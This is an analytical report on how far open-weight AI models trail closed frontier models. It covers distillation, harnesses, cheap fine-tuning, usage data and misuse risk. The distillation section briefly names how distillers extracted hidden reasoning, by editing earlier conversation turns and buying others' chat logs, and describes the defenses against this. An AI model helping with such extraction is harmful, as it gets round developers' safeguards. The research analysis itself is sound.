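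Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Customers who opened accounts after August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which had been a way to extract hidden reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts, and Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts. It also turned away paying customers who wanted trillions of tokens. A company that doesn't block distillers earns more in the short run, and distillers can move to whichever company has the weakest defenses.

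They can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Even a 99% cut to the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would leave a billion, a quarter of what DeepSeek used to distill R1.

It is too early to see an effect on the lag. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, so Moonshot had probably done much of the training before the defenses were complete. Models that Chinese companies train in 2027 will be a better test. If those models fall several months further behind while the companies' compute keeps growing, distillation was a large part of how they had kept up.

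### Chips and automated research

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. American companies are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening. But Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China is more likely to make enough good chips of its own over a longer period. Fogelson and colleagues add that where performance has a ceiling, chip controls only delay a rival whose effective compute keeps growing.

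Automated research could widen the gap even if nobody's share of chips changed. A lab with the best model and the most computers to run it can do more research than its rivals, and it can keep the results to itself. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this effect to be noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years.

In the loss formula, secrecy moves progress from *g*, which everyone shares, to *k*, which only the leader has. If shared growth fell from 4.2 to 2 a year while the leader's total growth stayed the same, the gap after ten years would be 0.33 instead of 0.10. Fogelson and colleagues are right that the gap would still close eventually as long as some progress was shared, but that is little help in forecasting the next decade. On a measure without a ceiling, such as time horizon, the gap would not close at all.

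## What fine-tuners and toolmakers add to released models

The lags measured so far are between models roughly as their developers released them. But after an open model is released, people fine-tune it, compress it and build harnesses around it. If this work adds much capability, forecasts that treat open models as delayed copies underestimate them. If it only makes existing capabilities cheaper or easier to use, those forecasts are right about what open models can do but underestimate how many people can use them.

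### Improvements measured in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such work, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* gets a certain score on a test, and an improvement such as access to a web browser raises the score. The next step is to estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the browser would need to reach the higher score. The gain is

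*C*′ / *C*.

A gain of five means the improvement helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Most of the gains were above five, and some were above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from published papers instead of running experiments, so many of their estimates are lower bounds.

| Improvement | Developed mainly at | Gain on some tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
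|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Meta | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | OpenAI | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step when asked | Google | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | OpenAI | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Working as an agent that learns from its mistakes | University of Illinois | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

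In the earlier example of two developers with different budgets, the frontier developer's effective compute grew almost 17-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain is worth about seven months of progress, which is as long as many of the measured lags. But outsiders can't shorten the lag by that much, because the leading developers can use the same techniques. The gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its performance at that task as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but didn't help on many other tests.

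Large companies developed most of the improvements in the table and now build them into their products. In 2022 a user had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but two years later OpenAI trained o1 to do it without being prompted. Outsiders could therefore add more to the models covered by the 2023 estimates than they can to today's models.

### Harnesses for programming

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on tasks from SWE-Bench Verified in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran every model with nothing changed, a check most earlier comparisons left out.

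No harness was best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes between success and failure, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model changed 26%. On the easier tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 70 to 79% depending on the harness, well below Claude Opus 5.5's 93 to 95%. Qwen's lowest score came with OpenCode, which stopped when the model's answer exceeded a length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

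The harness had a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but Liu and Han did not detect any increase in the number of tasks it solved.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models on 642 tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and differences between tasks 32%.

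The choice of harness used to affect scores more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5, about a year newer, scored 76.8% with a harness of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

The gains persist in less familiar kinds of work. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score only from 33.7% to 34.3% on repairing faults in existing software, but from 45.1% to 52.5% on writing a whole program that behaved like a given one.

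Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see which helped DeepSeek V4 Pro write programs. Tools for reading and editing files raised its score by 3.5 points. Helpers with a narrow job, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's, raised it by 4.5 points. Compressing the earlier conversation to save memory lowered the score by 3.9 points, probably because the model lost requirements it still needed.

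But compression helps when memory is short, as it often is for people who run models at home. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time and eight minutes per task. A harness that shortened old results and stepped in when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The harness also helped three other models without adjustment.

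It is less clear whether weaker models generally gain more from a good harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses. By one measure, weaker models' scores depended more on the harness (a correlation of −0.73). The pattern disappeared when only complete solutions counted (+0.16).

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on AI research tasks, which matter most to forecasts of automated research. The open Kimi-K2.7-Code trailed two closed models in all three harnesses tested. A better harness made Kimi more consistent from one attempt to the next but hardly improved its best attempt.

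### Harnesses for mathematics

The most impressive results for an open model in an open harness are in mathematics. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HOA, in which one copy of a model writes a solution and another looks for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first copy can look up facts in a prepared reference work. For formal proofs, a separate program checks every step and confirms that the model has proved the original statement and not an easier one.

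With the open-weight Kimi K3, HOA got full marks on the 2026 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and informatics, and 97.1% in chemistry. This matched or beat GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own harness, but both systems scored at or near full marks, so these tests don't measure how far apart the models are on harder problems. On Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, HOA solved 251 of 304 problems with GPT-5.6, while the public leaderboard listed 112 for GPT-5.6 without HOA. Some of that gain probably comes from extra computation, since HOA repeats rounds of writing and review.

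HOA extends Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and its developers work at Nvidia, Amazon and several leading universities. It is therefore better evidence that a published system can improve a model than that hobbyists can improve one.

Elaborate harness design may also matter less than the model. The harness in *h1* (2026) mostly lets a model keep trying until its budget runs out. It proved 43 theorems from a very hard algebra benchmark using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, at up to $14.35 per problem. A model built specially for formal proofs had proved 34. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a minimal agent resolved more than three times as many open conjectures about number sequences as AlphaProof Nexus had with an elaborate search.

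### How fine-tuning became cheap

Fine-tuning a model needs much more memory than using it. For each parameter that it changes, the computer usually needs about 16 bytes to store the parameter, the direction in which to change it, and running averages of earlier changes. Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Many of a model's parameters sit in large square grids. A grid *W* with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million of them. Low-rank fine-tuning replaces *W* with

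*W* + *B* × *A*,

where *B* has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 5,000 columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but together they contain only 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. Only these numbers change during training.

Quantization then shrinks the part that stays fixed. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits it should take 13.5, and the actual file for Qwen3.6 27B is 15 gigabytes, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), because such files hold more than the bare 4-bit numbers. If the small addition has 100 million parameters, the memory needed for training is as follows:

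| Method | Original parameters | Parameters in training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Included in training | 27 billion × 16 bytes | 432 GB |
| Low-rank | 54 GB | 100 million × 16 bytes = 1.6 GB | 55.6 GB |
| Low-rank, with the original at 4 bits | 15 GB | 1.6 GB | 16.6 GB |

The computer also needs some memory for the text it is processing. Even so, the third method can fit on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes, while the first needs a group of data-center chips. Microsoft researchers reduced the memory needed by introducing low-rank fine-tuning in 2021, and a University of Washington team reduced it further in 2023 by combining low-rank fine-tuning with 4-bit quantization.

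*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that this small addition works about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when a model learns by trial and error. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) suggests this is because a model learning that way has to absorb far less information than one learning from examples. Low-rank training is therefore better for bringing out a skill than for teaching a model a new subject.

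### What cheap training achieves

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe how a small team at Ai2 with 32 graphics chips trained an open programming agent for about $2,000. Earlier methods planted bugs in software and ran tests to check the repairs, which required a working set of tests for every piece of software. The Ai2 team instead asked a stronger model, the teacher, to improve the code around a randomly chosen function and then write a description of the change. The teacher next tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The share of the original lines that reappeared,

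*r* = (lines in both versions) / (lines in the first version),

helped the team decide which attempts to use as training examples.

The finished agent, which has 32 billion parameters, solved up to 54.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, while the best closed models at the time solved more than 70%. But after training on about 8,000 examples from a single codebase, which cost $1,300, the student matched or beat its teacher on that code. A company could do the same with private software that no frontier lab has seen. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the usual limit of distillation, that a student can rarely go much beyond its teacher in general.

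Other projects have found similarly large gains on narrow tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 11.1% to 33.3% on programming tasks that involve looking at a screen. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a project in which training on fewer than 500 successful examples raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Verified by 14 points. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to write olympiad proofs. The model scored 57% on an olympiad proof benchmark when used with a harness that let it write up to two million tokens per problem.

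Specialized models do less well outside their specialty. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) found that small models trained for formal proofs did especially badly on a second benchmark, while large general models did well on both. A specialized model's best score therefore doesn't show that the lag has shrunk in general.

### Two million models, mostly unused

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A developer who uploads a modified model can name the model it came from, and Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 immediate descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned models, and only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants.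 The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveled off.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are, but they compared the models' descriptions rather than their abilities. The trees are incomplete too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong.

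*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gauges demand for these models using Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download per user, model and day. Just over a million of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 all-time downloads each, and together they accounted for 2.4% of the total. The 2,875 most downloaded models, or 0.15%, accounted for half.

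As a group, derived models are downloaded often. Models fine-tuned on examples accounted for 21% of downloads and models with further pre-training for another 16%, although the companies that made the originals must have released some of these models themselves. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, more than 22% of downloads went to three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which mainly convert other people's models into formats that run efficiently on particular hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* calls such developers a new layer between the companies that train models and the people who use them.

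The most popular work that fine-tuners and toolmakers do on released models is thus a kind of packaging, which can matter a great deal. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, the mean size of downloaded models grew from under one billion parameters to about 20 billion, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Some users can now run very large models, but most downloads are still of small ones.

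### Earlier frontier models on a gaming card

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 in July 2025 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out in December 2024, a little under eight months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers tune small models to particular tests more often than they do larger ones, so the real delay may be longer.

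The finding held up in 2026, with the same caveat. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) rated Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5 at its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A small model has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning doesn't make up for that.

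By the fall, Qwen3.8-27B was solving about 75% of SWE-Bench Verified, combining Liu and Han's easier and harder tasks. CAISI had measured 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. However, Liu and Han ran Qwen at 16 bits, and it would have to be compressed to fit on a gaming card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that 4-bit compression lowers the Intelligence Index score of a model of this kind by one to three points.

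The same article tracked the best open model that an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could run. Its score on one version of the index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, a real and large increase, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, twice as fast as Moore's law, but the comparison with transistor counts means little because the index has no natural zero.

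In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who develops software for local AI, expects past gains to continue and predicted that within about 18 months one gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, then among the largest open models. Whether this happens depends mostly on large companies, since Alibaba and Google trained the small models that made the past gains possible.

### Three cases of outside work

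Low-cost copies of reasoning models drew much attention in early 2025. On 31 January, a team from Stanford, the University of Washington, Ai2 and a startup released s1, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. By Epoch AI's figures, s1 scored 59.6% on a test of difficult science questions, against 47% for the original Qwen model. DeepSeek's own reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B, released nine days before s1, scored 62%.

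*Tina* (2025) reduced the cost further in April. Its developers used low-rank training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their best version cost $9 to train and test. It scored 43.3% on the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition, compared with the 28.9% DeepSeek had reported for the starting model, a difference of about four of the 30 questions. The starting model was the smallest of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so two large developers had already paid for most of the ability. These projects showed that reasoning training was cheap once a suitable model existed, but OpenAI and DeepSeek had both trained reasoning models earlier.

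An individual developer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, was the first to compress DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model has 284 billion parameters and would take up 568 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and is known as antirez, stored most of the parameters at about two bits and the most sensitive ones at eight. This reduced the model to 80.8 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits per parameter, which fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. His version was publicly available by May 2026, less than three weeks after DeepSeek published the model. The compression added no ability and probably removed a little, but it let owners of such laptops run a model they otherwise couldn't.

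OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, is the best example of an outsider finding a new use. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 under another name. It takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can keep working when nobody is typing. It became very popular in early 2026, though the frontier labs had been selling agents for some time. By June, researchers had published a benchmark for "OpenClaw-style" harnesses, which Liu and Han cite.

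OpenClaw depended on large labs for its models, and many early users chose Anthropic's closed Claude. An inventor outside the large labs evidently doesn't need open weights if a lab sells access on acceptable terms, though open weights protect the inventor if those terms change. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, but OpenClaw remained open source.

### What the labs absorb

A lab can take in an outside idea through a move like Steinberger's, or by training its next model to do without outside tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found that one elaborate harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with its successor. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 solved almost exactly as many tasks when they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools or used a version of Claude Code from a year earlier.

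Critics can reply that an outside idea still speeds up the frontier when a lab adopts it. None of these studies measures how often this happens, so the 20% share for outsiders in the earlier calculation about OpenBrain is a guess. The cases suggest that outsiders more often find a cheaper method or a new use than a new general ability. The largest general advances, including reasoning models, came from developers that could train a new model at scale.

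Leaving out fine-tuners and toolmakers therefore matters mainly for forecasts of what people can do with an open model a year after its release, because a test on release day misses later gains. On narrow tasks, those gains can be as large as the tripling in *CUA-SWE*, and nobody can test every version people will make. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety margin, with developers taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level in case later improvements carry it there. Developers who release open weights have to get that margin right at the time of release.

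## Who uses open models, and for what

Fine-tuning and better harnesses change what people could do with an open model, but it is harder to observe what they actually do with it. Download counts don't show how much people use a model, and the other measures have gaps too. If a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers, that use doesn't appear in traffic figures from online marketplaces or in the revenue of companies that sell access to models. A survey of developers might include the hospital, but wouldn't show how much work the model did.

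### What developers and companies report

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of the developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were most popular in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, where 89% of developers used them.

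But only 51% of the developers who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or working system, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying each figure by the share of developers who used that kind of model gives about 40% of all developers running an open model in production and 45% running a closed one. The 12-point gap among users shrinks to about four points among all developers.

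Among the 954 professional developers in the survey, production rates for closed models rose with company size, from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees, while rates for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that open models need better tools for hosting and updating them. It rules out a lack of money or expertise as the obstacle because large companies have more of both. Another possible reason for the gap is that large companies prefer to buy a service from a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for it.

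Mozilla lists the obstacles that developers named:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialized support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

The most common obstacle is a cost, which fits poorly with Mozilla's summary that the problem is "tooling, not budget". Mozilla's better evidence is that developers who had given up on open models complained about costs no more often than those who still used them, but complained more about operating the models. The low figure for model quality as an obstacle may also be misleading, because SlashData reports it for developers who use open models, which probably leaves out people who thought the models too weak to try.

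Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The production gap is more believable because it is an awkward finding for Mozilla. Mozilla's explanation for the gap deserves more suspicion, because Mozilla is calling for investment in the tools it finds missing.

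Other business surveys have similar problems. McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, found in its 2025 survey *Open source technology in the age of AI* that 63% of respondents' organizations used an open model, as did 72% of those in the technology industry. These figures count an organization that runs its main product on an open model the same as one where a single employee is trying it out. Business Standard (2026) reports another of Mozilla's figures, that AI projects with support from an established technology vendor reach production 67% of the time. This fits the view that support matters, but companies that pay for support may also be more committed to finishing.

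### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers send requests to more than 400 open and closed models through one account. It publishes how many tokens each model processes, which makes it the best public record of actual use. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, used these data to estimate the share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

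| Week beginning | Total tokens | Closed models from the four US labs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 23% |

The rest includes both open models and closed models from other companies. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the venture investor Tunguz, puts the open share at 69% of the tokens from models that could be classified.

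The four labs' closed models processed almost three times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January, while use of all other models grew more than 15-fold. Most of the fall in the labs' share therefore came from new use rather than from people abandoning closed models.

Chinese developers made most of the popular open models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion, or 31% of the total.

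These figures aren't shares of the whole market, because they leave out requests sent directly to a developer's own service, the large cloud companies, chat apps such as ChatGPT, and models that people run themselves. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service designed for comparing models and switching between them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handled 100 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2026, about 2% of the world's total. Google alone processed 3,200 trillion. OpenRouter now handles twice as many tokens in a week as it did in a month then, so its share has probably grown.

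A lot of open use is missing from OpenRouter's data too. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At that rate, it would process more tokens in a week than OpenRouter did in the week to 22 November.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work. An agent may reread the same instructions and files at every step, and each reading adds to the token count. Some models also write more than others. On one set of tests, Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens, while the median for other models was about 63 million. If one company gave a job to Kimi K3 and another gave the same job to a typical model, Kimi K3 would appear about twice as popular by token count.

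### Cheap work and expensive work

The ranking is different when models are compared by spending. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business news report, gives OpenRouter's figures for spending by task. Software accounts for 40% of spending on the platform, and the largest part of that is writing code, where Claude Opus 5.5 receives 22% of the money and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro receives 10%. The DeepSeek model that processes 31% of the platform's tokens receives only 5%.

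*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, describes customers using closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as examples of the cheaper work. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Even if they did, the other 5% could bring in most of the revenue.

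Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place shows that the division is not strict. But people who can choose freely still pay extra for closed models when the work is difficult. This supports Kokotajlo's view that the newest model matters most, at least for such work.

### Why closed models cost more and sold better

In 2025 this preference for closed models seemed stronger than price and performance could explain. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue, although open models were far cheaper and scored about 90% as high on a test of difficult science questions. The paper's summary gives the price difference as a factor of six, but the paper's average prices per million tokens, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, differ by a factor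 of eight.

Nagle and Yue estimated that open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed ones, after adjusting for price and test scores. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and beat it on science and programming tests, but GPT-4.1 got far more traffic.

They then calculated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. If they found one, they assumed that all the closed model's traffic moved to it. Spending would have fallen by a median of 71%. They estimated the whole market for such services at $35.1 billion in 2025, which implies a saving of $24.8 billion.

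The multiplication is correct, but the market figure is doubtful. It starts from Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth. Menlo Ventures is another investor in OpenRouter. For the figure to be right, spending in the second half would have to be about three times as high as in the first. The calculation also assumes that customers everywhere choose models as OpenRouter's customers do. Customers could have made some of the saving by moving to a newer closed model, so part of the $24.8 billion reflects slowness to upgrade to any model, open or closed.

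Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for the pattern but can't separate them with their data. Tests may miss qualities that matter in real work. Switching means rewriting prompts and checking everything again. Managers may also feel safer with a famous supplier, or wrongly believe that a Chinese model running on their own servers will send their data to China. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a reliable service either. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand.

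The 2026 traffic makes some of these reasons less convincing. Brand loyalty and fear of Chinese models would normally fade slowly, but open models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose sharply within six months. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Customers in 2025 may therefore have been right that open models were worse than their scores suggested, and the longer lags on private tests also support this.

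Price also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. *State of AI* found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. This compares different models, and better ones usually cost more, so it is weak evidence of how customers would respond if one model became cheaper. Björkegren cites a study by Mert Demirer and colleagues that found the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and capabilities. Individual firms do switch when the saving is large. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

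In July 2026 Mozilla said that open models did about a third of real-world AI work but earned only 4% of the revenue. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for OpenRouter in the summer of 2025. If Mozilla took its figure from there, the figure was a year out of date and covered only a small part of the market.

### Do organizations set the pace?

Switching models is a small change compared with reorganizing work around AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit much sooner unless testing also gets faster.

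They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly compared it to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore agree with critics of lab-centered forecasts about who will have the technology, but disagree that access will quickly lead to large effects.

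Their article announces a new research organization and describes its founders' outlook, so the evidence must come from other sources. The developer survey gives some support. Even among people already building AI into their applications, almost half of those using open models and more than a third of those using closed models had nothing in production.

Anthropic's sales, by contrast, are evidence that companies can adopt AI very quickly for some jobs. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that its annualized revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since it released its programming agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. AI may be unusually easy to adopt for programming, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works and often needs nobody else's approval to use a new tool. A hospital that wants AI to handle referrals has to change several people's jobs and decide who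 is responsible for mistakes.

Some forecasters would reply that a superintelligent AI could do the work itself without waiting for organizations to adapt. Adoption figures from 2026 can't settle whether this is true, because they cover much weaker systems.

Forecasters who leave out open models will underestimate how many people can afford a given capability. If they also assume that a capability has effects as soon as it exists, they will expect those effects too early. These errors push a forecast of economic impact in opposite directions, so a forecaster who makes both could still get the total about right.

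### What an economic forecast needs

Suppose a closed model can first do a certain job today, open models follow after *L* months, and an organization then needs *M* months to reorganize its work around an open model. The open model starts to affect that organization after

*L* + *M*

months. If *M* is 24, doubling the lag from four months to eight moves the date from month 28 to month 32. Being wrong by half about *M* moves it by a year. If *M* is one month, as it might be for a programmer, the lag is most of the delay. The long argument over whether open models trail by four months or eight therefore matters for programming, but much less for hospitals.

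An economic forecast also needs to include the price of a capability, because a lower price brings in customers who would otherwise go without. It should not use the labs' revenue to measure how much work AI does. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, a company that spends $1 million on closed models could buy the same number of tokens from open models for about $124,000. If it switched, measured revenue from that work would fall by 88%, although the company might get just as much done. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to create more total value than the leading labs capture, but expects that value to be harder to see because it will be spread among so many companies.

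Customers affect when a capability will first exist only because their money pays for the next model, so the labs' revenue is the right figure for forecasting that date.

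## Misuse risk when capable models can be downloaded

Criminals face few of the obstacles that keep a hospital from reorganizing around AI, since they need nobody's approval to try a new model. Forecasts of misuse also depend more on how widely models spread than forecasts of capability do, because harm depends on how many people have an ability and want to misuse it.

Suppose *N* groups have a dangerous capability and want to use it, and each has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

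1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is 1% with one group, 9.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The risk rises with *N* even if the best model never improves. Only groups with a motive count toward *N*, however, so a million downloads by students would not raise the risk. Kokotajlo's view that an engineered pandemic was unlikely before 2028 rested partly on a guess that *N* was close to zero.

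A company that hosts a model can lower *N* by closing accounts and *p* by improving its filters, but the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, adds that a repaired version helps only if users choose to install it. It therefore advises developers of open models to set stricter limits before release.

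The framework also predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes hardware and skill. But a group without hardware can rent a hosted copy cheaply if it accepts that the host may see what it is doing.

### Marginal risk and the adaptation period

The marginal risk of a release is the difference the release makes:

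*M* = *P*(harm with the release) − *P*(harm without it).

People without the new model still have search engines, textbooks, older open models and closed models they can trick into helping. If the yearly chance of a given kind of attack is 2% with the release and 1.7% without it, the release accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 2%.

Marginal risk also depends on what others have already published. Releasing a model adds almost no risk when an equally good one is already available. But if ten developers in turn each publish a slightly better model, and each release adds 0.2 points, the total rises by two points even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Forecasters need this total rather than the marginal risk that a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish.

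In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues listed what sets downloadable models apart and proposed steps for estimating their marginal risk. An analyst first describes the threat, then the risk and defenses that exist without open models, then the evidence that open models add to the risk, and finally how easily defenses could adapt. They concluded that research at the time was too thin to estimate the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

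The adaptation period is the time defenders have before a capability spreads beyond anyone's control. The lag sets an upper limit on it, but defenders can't use all of that time. If open models take *L* months to match a closed model, defenders wait *a* months for access to the closed one, and repairs take *r* months, the time to spare is

*L* − *a* − *r*.

Companies that Anthropic did not choose for Mythos Preview waited two months for Fable 5, a similar model. If downloadable models lagged Mythos Preview by six months, these companies would have had four months to find and fix their weaknesses before a comparable model could be downloaded.

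The same lag helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, though its customers may take months to install the update. Developing a new vaccine or building a national stock of masks takes much longer, so a six-month adaptation period could be enough against hackers but nearly useless against an engineered pathogen.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

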